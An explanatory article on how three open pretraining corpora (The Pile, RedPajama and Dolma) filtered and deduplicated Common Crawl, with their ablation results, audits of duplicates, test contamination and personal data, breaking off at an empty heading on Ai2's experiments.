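# Common Crawl in open LLM datasets: The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma

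## Common Crawl and The Pile, 2020–2022

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Most developers do not publish the corpora they make from it. Three projects published theirs and explained how they made them: The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020; RedPajama, which the company Together began in 2023; and Dolma, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has issued in several versions since 2023. All three used Common Crawl but cleaned it in different ways.

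### The archive and why it needs cleaning

Common Crawl is a non-profit founded in 2007. It says its archive holds more than 300 billion pages, which it publishes in releases called snapshots, named by year and week. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, the latest snapshot, CC-MAIN-2026-47, holds 2.20 billion pages (382 TiB uncompressed) fetched between 6 and 19 November.

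Each snapshot comes in two main formats. WARC files hold the raw page with its HTML, and WET files hold the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from it. The November WARC files take up 87.78 TiB compressed and the WET files 6.03 TiB, so anyone short of bandwidth or computing power has a strong reason to start with WET. Either format may hold only part of a page, because the crawler cut off content at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has cut it off at 5 MiB since.

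Common Crawl deliberately does not filter the content it collects. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study, draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer. It explains that the staff keep hate speech in the archive because some researchers want to study it. Baack also warns against treating the archive as a representative sample of the web. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, English dominates, and a growing number of large sites, including Facebook and the *New York Times*, block the crawler.

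Common Crawl's text needs processing before a model can learn much from it. Extraction separates a page's content from boilerplate such as menus and footers. Language identification picks out pages in the wanted language. A quality filter, either a hand-written rule or a trained classifier, decides which documents or lines to keep, so "quality" means whatever the filter measures. Deduplication removes repeats. For exact copies, engineers often use a Bloom filter, a compact table of items already seen that can occasionally mistake a new item for an old one but never the reverse. For near copies, they use MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers. The share of numbers two documents have in common estimates how much their text overlaps.

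These steps discard most of the crawl. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a model from the Allen Institute for AI, engineers ran 104 snapshots through simple rules that removed 76% of the pool, then through an English filter that removed another 2.5%. They put the English filter last because it was the slowest step and the order didn't affect the result.

### An open corpus after GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI took 41 monthly portions of Common Crawl from 2016 to 2019 and reduced them from 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB, which made up 60% of the training mix. OpenAI described the data but did not release it.

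EleutherAI wanted a corpus on which others could train models of that kind. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao write in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) that collections derived from Common Crawl had been the only single sources with enough human-written text for this. The members worked in their own time, without funding, and collected everything between June and September 2020. People who helped gather new data were invited to be authors of the paper.

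*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) argues for variety as well as openness. Gao and colleagues expected a model to pick up more general knowledge from many smaller, carefully chosen sources than from web pages alone, so they combined 22 sources, 14 of them new datasets, into 825 GiB of mostly English text. The largest source is Pile-CC, the portion taken from Common Crawl.

| Source | Contents | Raw size (GiB) | Share of weighted total |
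|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | 227.12 | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical articles | 90.27 | 14.40% |
| Books3 | Pirated books | 100.96 | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 62.77 | 10.01% |
| ArXiv | Research preprints | 56.21 | 8.96% |
| GitHub | Computer code | 95.16 | 7.59% |
| 16 others | Court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, chat logs, subtitles and more | 192.69 | 28.86% |

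Pile-CC makes up 27.5% of The Pile's raw bytes but only 18.11% of the weighted training data, because one full pass over The Pile includes Pile-CC once, most of the academic sources twice and Wikipedia three times. Common Crawl's share is much smaller than the 60% it had in GPT-3's training data.

Gao and colleagues had some evidence that the other 21 sources were not redundant. They measured how well GPT-3 predicted each source, adjusting roughly for the difficulty of the text, and found that it did worst on academic writing, court opinions, patents, code and mathematics. They also fitted topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, to each source and found that programming, logic, physics and law were largely absent from the topics in Pile-CC.

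### How EleutherAI made Pile-CC

The team began by dividing the list of WARC files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processing 22 randomly chosen chunks, or 0.6% of the list.

The Pile's team ran language detection first to save computation, which is also why it came last in Olmo 3. The program pycld2 can identify a language directly from HTML, and it ran much faster than the extractor. Passing on only pages where English was the most common language cut the total computation by about half. The extractor also required the language to be specified in advance, and its settings suited English best.

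EleutherAI used jusText to extract The Pile's Common Crawl text. Using WET files would have taken far less computation, but Gao and colleagues considered them poor because they contain boilerplate within otherwise usable documents, and a filter that keeps or drops whole documents cannot remove it. Google's engineers had removed boilerplate from C4, their 2019 corpus, with rules such as deleting every line that lacks closing punctuation, but the EleutherAI team considered these rules too aggressive. The team also looked at Trafilatura, which preserved tables and page structure better but left in so much boilerplate that they would have needed a further cleaning step. The evidence for jusText is thin, because the team lacked the resources for the benchmark of extractors they had planned and chose by looking at the output.

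The team then filtered pages for quality with fastText, a quick, shallow method that classified pages using their single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained the classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, whose pages each had a combined Reddit score of at least 3. A high-quality page in Pile-CC is therefore one that resembles pages Reddit users upvoted.

The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1. A hard cut-off would keep everything above some score and nothing below it. The team instead borrowed a softer rule from the appendix of the GPT-3 paper, where Brown and colleagues print it as a line of code: draw a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α, and keep the page if the number is greater than 1 minus the score. The documentation of NumPy, the software library that supplies the draw, gives its probability density as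 α/(x + 1)^(α+1) for x ≥ 0. Adding up that density from 1 − s upwards gives the chance that a page with score s survives:

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

| Page's score | Chance of survival at α = 3 (Pile-CC) | Chance of survival at α = 9 (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 75.1% | 42.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A page that scores 0.9 is six times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0 when α = 3, and more than two hundred times as likely when α = 9. Brown and colleagues chose 9 to match the scores their classifier gave to WebText, OpenAI's collection of pages linked from Reddit, and they wanted to keep a few unusual documents. The EleutherAI team chose 3 because it produced the amount of text they needed. That setting kept 23.9% of documents, compared with the 6.0% that α = 9 would have kept.

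Finally, the team removed duplicates using MinHash with ten hash functions, treating documents as duplicates at an estimated overlap of about one half. This marked 26% of the Common Crawl documents as duplicates. They estimated that comparing every pair of documents would have taken several hundred thousand years, so they used an index to compare only likely matches. Their database was corrupted about three quarters of the way through the first attempt, and they eventually ran the job in memory on one large machine for several days. They did not have enough memory to deduplicate The Pile as a whole, so a page in Pile-CC may well also appear in another component. The finished Pile-CC has 54,953,117 documents.

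Nobody had yet tested whether α = 3 was a good setting. The lead author did so a year later in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021). He used the same rule and the same kind of classifier to make six training sets from Common Crawl, with α ranging from 1 to 8. Each set was 40 GB, so that only the strictness of the filter varied. He then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the sets and compared them on 13 tasks. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell, and on almost every task the best model came from less heavily filtered data than the strictest set.

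Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people optimise hard for it. A very strict filter selects for whatever makes a page look like OpenWebText2. To check, he trained another classifier to recognise text resembling a collection of books. The share of such text in the filtered crawl stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The strictest setting he tried discarded 93%, and by his figures OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% for GPT-3. His results undercut the assumption that discarding more of the crawl always leaves better text. They don't show that GPT-3's filter was too strict, because he did not expect the exact thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, and several of the 13 tasks gave no clear trend.

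### The Pile against CC-100 and raw crawl

Gao and colleagues tested The Pile as a whole by training three 1.3-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They trained one on The Pile, one on the English part of CC-100 (a corpus filtered from Common Crawl with Meta's CCNet pipeline), and one on raw WET text filtered only for English. They cut each training set to about 40 GB and removed passages that overlapped with the tests.

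Their main measure was bits per byte, which expresses how many bits a model needs, on average, to encode each byte of a text it is predicting. Lower is better. The formula is

bits per byte = (L_T / L_B) × ℓ / ln 2

where ℓ is the model's average loss per token, L_T the length of the text in tokens and L_B its length in bytes. With the tokeniser of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, The Pile has 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a loss of 2.23 per token comes to 0.94 bits per byte. Perplexity, the more usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Bits per byte does not.

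| Training data | The Pile's test set (bits per byte) | WikiText (perplexity) | LAMBADA (perplexity) | LAMBADA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.9433 | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 (English) | 1.3293 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 1.1275 | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% |

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a reader could guess it only from the whole passage. The model trained on The Pile clearly did best on WikiText, perhaps partly because The Pile includes Wikipedia articles. On LAMBADA, it did about as well as the model trained on CC-100.

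Surprisingly, the first column shows that a model trained on raw crawl text, menus included, predicted The Pile's test set better than one trained on CC-100. Gao and colleagues attribute this to CCNet's filter, which scores pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia. In their account, CC-100 excluded pages whose perplexity was too high or too low, and so lost text that was either very unlike Wikipedia or very like it. They recommend caution in filtering Common Crawl, to protect its diversity.

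The results by source mostly fit the hypothesis that filtering made CC-100 less diverse. On GitHub code, the CC-100 model scored 1.65 bits per byte and the raw-crawl model 0.93. On the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, they scored 2.71 and 1.49. Both sources are very different from English encyclopedia articles. But the raw-crawl model also did better on 21 of the 22 sources, all except film and television subtitles. It even did better on Wikipedia (1.03 against 1.18), which is surprising given CC-100's better score on WikiText. The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the filter alone.

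The comparison also favours The Pile because the test set comes from the same 22 sources as The Pile's training set. The lead over raw crawl is smaller on Pile-CC, the part of the test set closest to ordinary web text, where the scores are 1.00 and 1.03. The results support mixing in academic papers, code and books, but because the team trained no model on Pile-CC alone, they don't show whether jusText and the Reddit-based classifier produced better web text than CCNet did. Gao's later experiment only partly answers that question, since he compared different strengths of one filter rather than different pipelines.

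### Documenting the contents

Gao and colleagues wrote that no one who built a dataset for very large language models had yet documented it seriously. Their main response was a datasheet, which answers standard questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people may use it. In the datasheet, Biderman and colleagues describe Pile-CC as "a tiny fraction" of Common Crawl, say they have "no idea how representative" each component is, and expect that some junk text got through their processing.

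The paper also reports that an automatic profanity checker flagged a larger share of words in Pile-CC than in The Pile as a whole or in most of its other components. The checker is crude, and the team ran it only on English sentences, partly because it flags the German article "die" as profane.

To examine bias, the Pile team counted which words share a sentence with terms for gender, religion and race. "Military" and "criminal" appeared more with "he", and "married" and "sexual" more with "she". "Radical" often appeared with "Muslim". The four words most strongly tied to phrases such as "black man" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary", and the words around such phrases had a more negative average sentiment than those around phrases for any other racial group in the analysis. The team acknowledged that such counts can't separate a slur from a news report about one.

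Having found this material, they left it in. Their stated policy was to "document" and not "eliminate" it, on the grounds that people use a general-purpose model in many settings and what is unsuitable in one may be useful in another. They did not apply the policy to everything. They left out the US Congressional Record because of a large quantity of extremely racist content, and they dropped Literotica, a site for erotic fiction, partly over its racial stereotypes, after they had already scraped and processed it. (They also rated each source for consent, which belongs with the later disputes over copyright.)

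### Faster AI, and whether to clean the data

Unusually for a dataset paper, *The Pile* has a section on whether the dataset should have been built. It raises the concern that speeding up AI development may be a mistake, because AI may soon outperform people at all economically relevant tasks and nobody yet knows how to align such systems with human interests. It gives three replies: competition and curiosity make technological development very hard to halt, researchers can only solve alignment by building and testing systems, and capable models will in any case have to be able to read morally objectionable text without adopting it. The paper "accept[s] the reality" that The Pile could bring powerful AI closer, and expresses the hope that careful documentation will encourage diligence in others.

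The first reply doesn't quite answer the objection about speed, because a delay could be worth having even if a halt is impossible. The second is stronger, since an open corpus lets outside researchers train and study models they could otherwise only read about. But EleutherAI could not choose who used the corpus. By January 2022, the models listed in the datasheet by Biderman and colleagues included EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo, as well as Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs, and Wu Dao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

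Gao and colleagues also argued that if a model produces hateful text, "attacking this problem from the training set side is unproductive". They reasoned that a person can read a racist article, understand it and reject it, and they wanted research into models that could do the same and learn from bad text what to avoid. They conceded that no such method existed yet, and said this was why they had excluded some data themselves.

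Five years later, EleutherAI published evidence that partly points the other way. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a dangerous subject from the training data would keep a model lastingly ignorant of it. The idea came from Stella Biderman, who had led the work on documentation and broader impact for The Pile. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, a newer corpus also derived from Common Crawl. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

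The filtered models did no better than chance when judging answers to questions on such biology one at a time, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models' ignorance persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Filtering the training data is therefore a substantial gain for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

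It doesn't refute the 2021 claim about racism and stereotypes, though, which were the subjects *The Pile* discussed. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models that had seen it. They suspect that filtering works against knowledge, which depends on precise facts in a few documents, but fails against propensities such as toxicity, which require no particular knowledge. So far this is a conjecture that fits a handful of results. Their own models were small and weren't trained to follow instructions, and the models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage.

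## RedPajama, 2023–2024

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size, and that Meta had trained it only on publicly available data. But they described each of their seven sources in about a paragraph and released none of the processed text. Meta also restricted the models to non-commercial research.

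Together AI set out to rebuild the data with partners including Ontocord.ai, ETH Zurich, Stanford and the Quebec institute Mila. The company wanted a reproduction that people could use commercially and a more transparent pipeline for researchers. It released the first version, RedPajama-V1, in spring 2023 and a very different second version that October. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) documents both.

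### How CCNet works

Both versions rely on CCNet, as LLaMA did. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta (*CCNet*, 2019) wanted it to work in many languages, so they avoided rules written for English. The pipeline divides a snapshot's WET files into about 1,600 shards of 5 GB and has three main steps.

The software first removes repeated paragraphs. It puts each paragraph in lower case, replaces numbers with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and reduces the result to a short code called a hash. Paragraphs with the same hash count as copies. Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text, and many were menus or cookie warnings, so this step removes much of the boilerplate that had led EleutherAI to avoid WET files.

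Comparing a shard with more shards removes more duplicate text but takes more memory. When Wenzek and colleagues compared a shard only with itself, 42% of its characters remained, and 28% remained when they compared it with 100 shards. They chose blocks of 50 shards, about 3% of a snapshot. The same paragraph can therefore remain once in each of a snapshot's 32 blocks. It can also remain in other snapshots, because CCNet processes each snapshot separately.

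Second, a fastText classifier identifies each page's language and discards any page on which its confidence is 0.5 or less. This step follows deduplication because English cookie warnings had caused the classifier to mislabel pages in other languages.

Third, CCNet scores each page by its likeness to Wikipedia. For each of 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a simple model on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it. For a text of N tokens, its perplexity is

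perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₄, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia. Cut-offs for each language divide the pages into a head (lowest perplexity), a middle and a tail, which Wenzek and colleagues meant to be equal in size.

They deleted nothing on the basis of this score because they had found valid text in the tail, including blog comments and specialist forums, whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. The score was still informative, since word representations trained on the English head solved 77.9% of a set of analogy questions, compared with 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

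### Rebuilding LLaMA's corpus

For version 1, Weber and colleagues ran CCNet on five snapshots (2019-30, 2020-05, 2021-04, 2022-05 and 2023-06), kept the English head and middle buckets, and discarded the tail. They describe the five as the first snapshot of each year, although 2019-30 dates from July. LLaMA's five snapshots date from 2017 to 2020, so three of RedPajama's are newer than all of them.

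Meta had also filtered pages with a classifier that recognised the kind of page Wikipedia cites. To imitate it, Weber and colleagues took 38 million links from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages and trained a fastText classifier on their individual words. They discarded every page scoring below 0.25, a cut-off that left about as much text as the Common Crawl portion of LLaMA's training data. EleutherAI had set the strictness of its Pile-CC filter in the same way.

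| Source | RedPajama-V1 tokens (billions) | Share of RedPajama-V1 | Share of LLaMA's training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 878 | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| C4 | 175 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| GitHub | 59 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| ArXiv | 28 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Books | 26 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Stack Exchange | 20 | 1.7% | 2.0% |

C4 also comes from Common Crawl, so the crawl supplies 1,053 of about 1,210 billion tokens, or 87%, compared with 82% for LLaMA. The shares differ partly because Meta's largest models trained on Wikipedia and the books more than twice, while RedPajama's shares include each text only once.

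C4 was the easy part, since Weber and colleagues could download it. Elsewhere they had to guess at details that Meta had left out:

| Part | What Meta disclosed | What Weber and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | Five, from 2017 to 2020 | One a year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Reference classifier | A linear model, with no training details | fastText on single words, with 300,000 training pages |
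| Classifier cut-off | Nothing | 0.25, to match LLaMA's size |
| GitHub filters | Tests of line length and character types, without thresholds | No line over 1,000 characters, an average of at most 100, at least 25% letters and digits, and further limits |
| Wikipedia | Copies from June to August 2022 | The copy of 20 March 2023 |
| Deduplicating books | Removal above 90% overlap, with no method | SimHash, a way of finding near copies |

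The books portion originally included Books3, which Together later withdrew over copyright.

### Testing the replica

To see how close it had come, the team trained the RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on version 1. On HELM, a collection of 16 tests, the 7B base model averaged 43.1, 4.1 points behind LLaMA-7B and 1.0 behind Falcon-7B. The 3B model scored 40.6, higher than two models of similar size trained on The Pile, Pythia (37.7) and GPT-Neo (35.7). But it was trained on 800 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia and 420 billion for GPT-Neo, so its higher score is weak evidence that RedPajama is a better dataset than The Pile.

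Four tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of possible answers account for about 60% of the 7B model's gap with LLaMA. Weber and colleagues write that the model trails only on tasks of this kind, but in their table it also trails on ten of the other twelve, and its average across those twelve is 2.2 points lower than LLaMA's.

On a second set of tests, the LM Evaluation Harness, LLaMA ties at 68.8 only if its score on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, is taken as 52.5. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had reported 72.8, which would put LLaMA ahead by about 2.5 points.

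The training hardware may have contributed to the gap. The team trained on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose older V100 chips don't support bfloat16, the number format now relied on for stable training of large models, so they had to use FP16. Both formats take 16 bits, but FP16 covers a much narrower range, so very small values can round to zero and large ones can overflow. The team compensated by rescaling the loss and by lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Meta had used 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B model. Weber and colleagues attribute the gap to both the FP16 training and the differences in data, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

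In a separate replication, OpenLM Research trained 3B and 7B *OpenLLaMA* models on a trillion tokens of RedPajama-V1. According to the software vendor PromptLayer, the 7B model used LLaMA's architecture and training settings and matched or exceeded LLaMA on several measures. If that second-hand account is right, Summit probably explains much of the shortfall.

### What audits found in version 1

The blocks in CCNet suggest that many duplicates should remain, and they did. The chip company Cerebras built SlimPajama by cleaning version 1 further. As Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SlimPajama-DC*, explain, the engineers first removed documents of under 200 characters, except in books and code, which cost 1.86% of documents. They then used MinHash to find near copies across all seven sources at once. Two documents A and B counted as copies if

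|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.8

where A and B are the sets of 13-word sequences in each.

This cut the corpus from 1.2 trillion tokens to 627 billion. Duplicates made up 49.6% of the bytes in the whole corpus, 63.8% in the Common Crawl portion, 46.2% in GitHub and 6.9% in C4. Shen and colleagues then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 330 billion tokens each. The model trained on RedPajama averaged 38.0 on four tests, and the one trained on the best SlimPajama mixture averaged 40.0. However, deduplication had also changed the proportions of the corpus, lowering Common Crawl's share to 52% and raising C4's to 27%. A model trained only on SlimPajama's Common Crawl text scored 38.5, barely above the RedPajama model. The best score, 41.0, came from a model trained on RefinedWeb, a heavily filtered and deduplicated web corpus made for the Falcon models.

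In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) hashed whole documents to find exact copies. Of the 930.5 million documents in version 1, 459.5 million (49%) had at least one exact copy elsewhere in the dataset. These fall into 218.9 million groups, so keeping one document from each group would remove 26% of the dataset. The most common document, a nearly empty template for plant names, appears 213,922 times.

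The audit also found test questions in the datasets. Elazar and colleagues searched for 82 test sets and counted a question as present if all parts of its input occurred in a single document, whether or not the answer did. Most of the sets were essentially absent, but RedPajama-V1 contained all of COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 67% of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The Pile contained 1.2% of COPA and 0.1% of RTE. RedPajama-INCITE-7B beat LLaMA on only two Harness tasks, one of which was COPA (88 to 85), so that small win is somewhat suspect.

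Elazar and colleagues estimated that RedPajama version 1 contains 35.2 million email addresses and 70.2 million phone numbers, some of which will belong to organisations. Per token, both are about half as common as in The Pile.

### Version 2 keeps almost everything

Weber and colleagues had to choose one set of filters for everyone in version 1, but in version 2 they let users choose their own. They ran all 84 snapshots from 2014 to April 2023 through CCNet and kept the head, middle and tail in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. CCNet still removed repeated paragraphs, but the team didn't discard any pages for low quality. Together AI's *FAQ* (2024) describes the result as "high-recall" rather than "high-precision", meaning it keeps the good text but also a lot of bad text.

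| Part of RedPajama-V2 | Documents (billions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 113.3 | 123.7 |
| Tail | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Head and middle | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| Head and middle, deduplicated | 20.8 | 30.4 |

English accounts for 90.5 trillion of the tokens. The tail holds 71% of the documents, although CCNet's cut-offs were meant to put only a third there.

Weber and colleagues attached 46 quality signals to the documents in the head and middle instead of filtering them. Each signal is a measurement, such as the share of words in capitals, stored with the stretch of text it applies to. Users set their own thresholds and can change them without processing the crawl again. The tail has no signals, so users must compute them before filtering it. For deduplication, the release includes MinHash signatures and a list of exact duplicates. Weber and colleagues found these duplicates with a Bloom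 filter, working back from the newest snapshot so that the latest copy is kept.

Some signals compare a page with Wikipedia, books or pages linked from Reddit. Many others reproduce two well-known sets of rules:

- **The C4 rules** work largely on lines. They delete lines without closing punctuation, very short lines and lines that mention JavaScript. They drop whole pages that have too few sentences, or that contain a curly bracket (a sign of code), the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a word on a list of obscenities.
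- **The Gopher rules**, which DeepMind wrote in 2021 for its model Gopher, judge whole documents. One half tests for natural language: a document should have 50 to 100,000 words with an average length of 3 to 10 characters, contain common words such as "the" and "of", and not consist mostly of symbols, bullet points or lines that trail off in an ellipsis. The other half tests for repetition. It rejects a document if, for example, its most frequent two-word phrase takes up more than 20% of the characters.

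### How much the filters helped

Weber and colleagues tested filters with data ablations, in which they trained otherwise identical models on differently curated data. They gave each 468-million-parameter model 100 billion tokens and averaged its scores on a set of standard tests. They also measured perplexity on Paloma, a collection of text from many domains. These are the main results for the 2023-14 snapshot, with three other corpora for comparison:

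| Training data | Average score (higher is better) | Paloma perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| V2, near copies removed, all Gopher rules | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| V2, near copies removed, C4 rules | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| V2, unfiltered | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| V2, exact copies removed | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| C4 | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| RedPajama-V1, Common Crawl only | 35.6 | 31.5 |

The RedPajama researchers had hoped to show that different filters can produce "wildly different" performance, but the differences in test scores were small. The best recipe for version 2 scored 1.2 points higher than no filtering and 0.3 lower than RefinedWeb. All 19 datasets they tried scored between 35.3 and 37.9. The table gives no margins of error, so a ranking based on a few tenths of a point could easily change in another run. The 1.2-point gain also can't be credited to the Gopher rules alone,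 because that recipe also removed near-duplicates, and no model was trained on data filtered only by removing near-duplicates.

Perplexity varied much more, and often in the opposite direction. The unfiltered snapshot gave the best result on Paloma, and the C4 rules raised perplexity from 31.1 to 56.9. Weber and colleagues attribute this partly to the range of domains in Paloma, which fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that filtering had made CC-100 less diverse. (Paloma also includes text from RedPajama-V1, which flatters that corpus.)

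The gaps were wider for models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. RefinedWeb scored 52.0, a version 2 recipe with all the Gopher rules scored 50.0, and one with only the natural-language half of the rules scored 47.9. The full rules therefore look worthwhile, but the best filtered version of RedPajama still scored 2 points below RefinedWeb, which others had already filtered. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger experiments.

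RedPajama's developers also acknowledge that they did not thoroughly check version 2 for test questions or analyse the personal data in it. These omissions are serious given what Elazar and colleagues found in version 1, and they leave both tasks to whoever trains on the corpus.

Users had downloaded version 1 of RedPajama more than 190,000 times by October 2023, according to Together AI's *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023). Weber and colleagues list Apple's OpenELM, Salesforce's XGen, Snowflake's Arctic and the Allen Institute's OLMo among the models that used RedPajama data. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) explains why Moxin, another open model, used the deduplicated SlimPajama instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, still counts RedPajama among the popular pretraining corpora and warns about its duplicates and personal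 data.

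## Dolma and the open corpora after it, 2023–2026

RedPajama's developers first rebuilt another company's corpus and then left the filtering to users. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) wanted a finished corpus to train its own OLMo models and to let outsiders study how training data shapes a model. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) write that no existing corpus was suitable. C4 and The Pile, with 175 and 387 billion tokens, were too small. RefinedWeb and RedPajama-V2 were large enough but contained only web pages. RedPajama-V1 came closest and partly inspired Dolma, but audits had found that it needed much more cleaning.

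The team set itself four goals:

- Follow the recipes behind other language models as far as anyone outside knows them. This is one reason Dolma is in English only.
- Where those recipes are silent or disagree, run experiments and choose whatever gives the best models.
- Collect 2 to 3 trillion tokens, enough to study how model size and data size interact.
- Depart from a recipe if following it would stop Ai2 from publishing the data responsibly.

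For Dolma, Ai2 put avoiding harm to individuals ahead of following earlier data recipes. It left out Books3, which Meta had used, and removed personal details, a step earlier recipes hadn't discussed. Soldaini and colleagues write that they would give up some performance or reproducibility to avoid significant harm.

### What version 1.6 contains

The paper describes version 1.6, which Ai2 distilled from about 200 TB of raw text:

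| Source | Contents | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | Code | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | Posts and comments | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | Public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Reference works | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |
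| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 | |

Elsewhere the paper gives the web portion as 2.28 trillion tokens, about 200 billion fewer than in the table. The difference is almost certainly C4, which Ai2 cleaned again and added to its own web text. The paper lists C4 at 175 billion tokens, slightly less than the difference, but token counts vary with the tokeniser.

Most of the code comes from the Stack, a collection of permissively licensed GitHub repositories. For Reddit, Ai2 started with 378 million posts from 2005 to 2023. It dropped short posts, comments with fewer than three net upvotes, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums. Reddit votes had also helped select text for The Pile, but in Dolma they applied only to Reddit's own posts.

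### The web pipeline

Ai2 took its web pages from 25 snapshots, 2020-05 to 2023-06, and ran them through these steps in order:

| Step | What it removes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CCNet | Repeated paragraphs and pages not in English | 84.2% of the data (175.1 TB to 27.7 TB) |
| URL deduplication | Further copies of the same web address | 53.2% of documents |
| Exact deduplication | Identical and empty documents | 14.9% of the documents left |
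| Gopher rules | Repetitive or unnatural text | 15.2% of characters |
| One C4 rule | Paragraphs without closing punctuation | 22.7% of characters |
| Toxicity classifiers | Hateful or sexually explicit sentences | 5.5–7.3% of content |
| Personal data filter | Email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers | Changes to about 0.02% of documents |
| Paragraph deduplication | Repeated and empty paragraphs | 18.7% of paragraphs |

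The two rounds of document deduplication leave 0.468 × 0.851, or about 40%, of the documents that came out of CCNet. The later percentages can't be multiplied this way, because they count different units and Ai2 did not measure all of them on the previous step's output.

URL deduplication removes a large share of documents because CCNet processes each snapshot separately, so a page that Common Crawl fetched in ten snapshots can remain in the data ten times. Comparing URLs takes little compute, so Ai2 did it first, which left far fewer documents to filter. It removed repeated paragraphs, such as the same author's byline under every article, at the end because deleting them breaks up documents and makes their content harder to analyse.

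All three rounds used a Bloom filter and looked only for exact matches. Two copies of a news story that differ by a word would both pass the document check, though the later paragraph check would catch the paragraphs they share. Ai2 used MinHash only indirectly, by taking code from the Stack, which had already been filtered with MinHash to remove near copies.

The team searched for personal data using fixed patterns because a trained detector would have been too slow on so much text. The software replaced each match with a placeholder in documents with five or fewer matches, and deleted documents with more.

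### Why Ai2 did not filter by likeness to Wikipedia

Ai2 ignored CCNet's Wikipedia score, which RedPajama-V1 had used to discard pages. Their paper cites the developers of Gopher and Falcon, who argued against filtering with trained models. Soldaini and colleagues also object to the term "quality filter" because, they say, any such filter selects text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

The team did check whether their hand-written rules had the same effect as the score. CCNet had put 21.9% of the content in the group most like Wikipedia, 28.5% in the middle group and 49.6% in the least similar group. To their surprise, the rules left these proportions unchanged. The score therefore picks up something that the rules miss, but the proportions don't show whether it is worth selecting for.

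### Ai2's experiments

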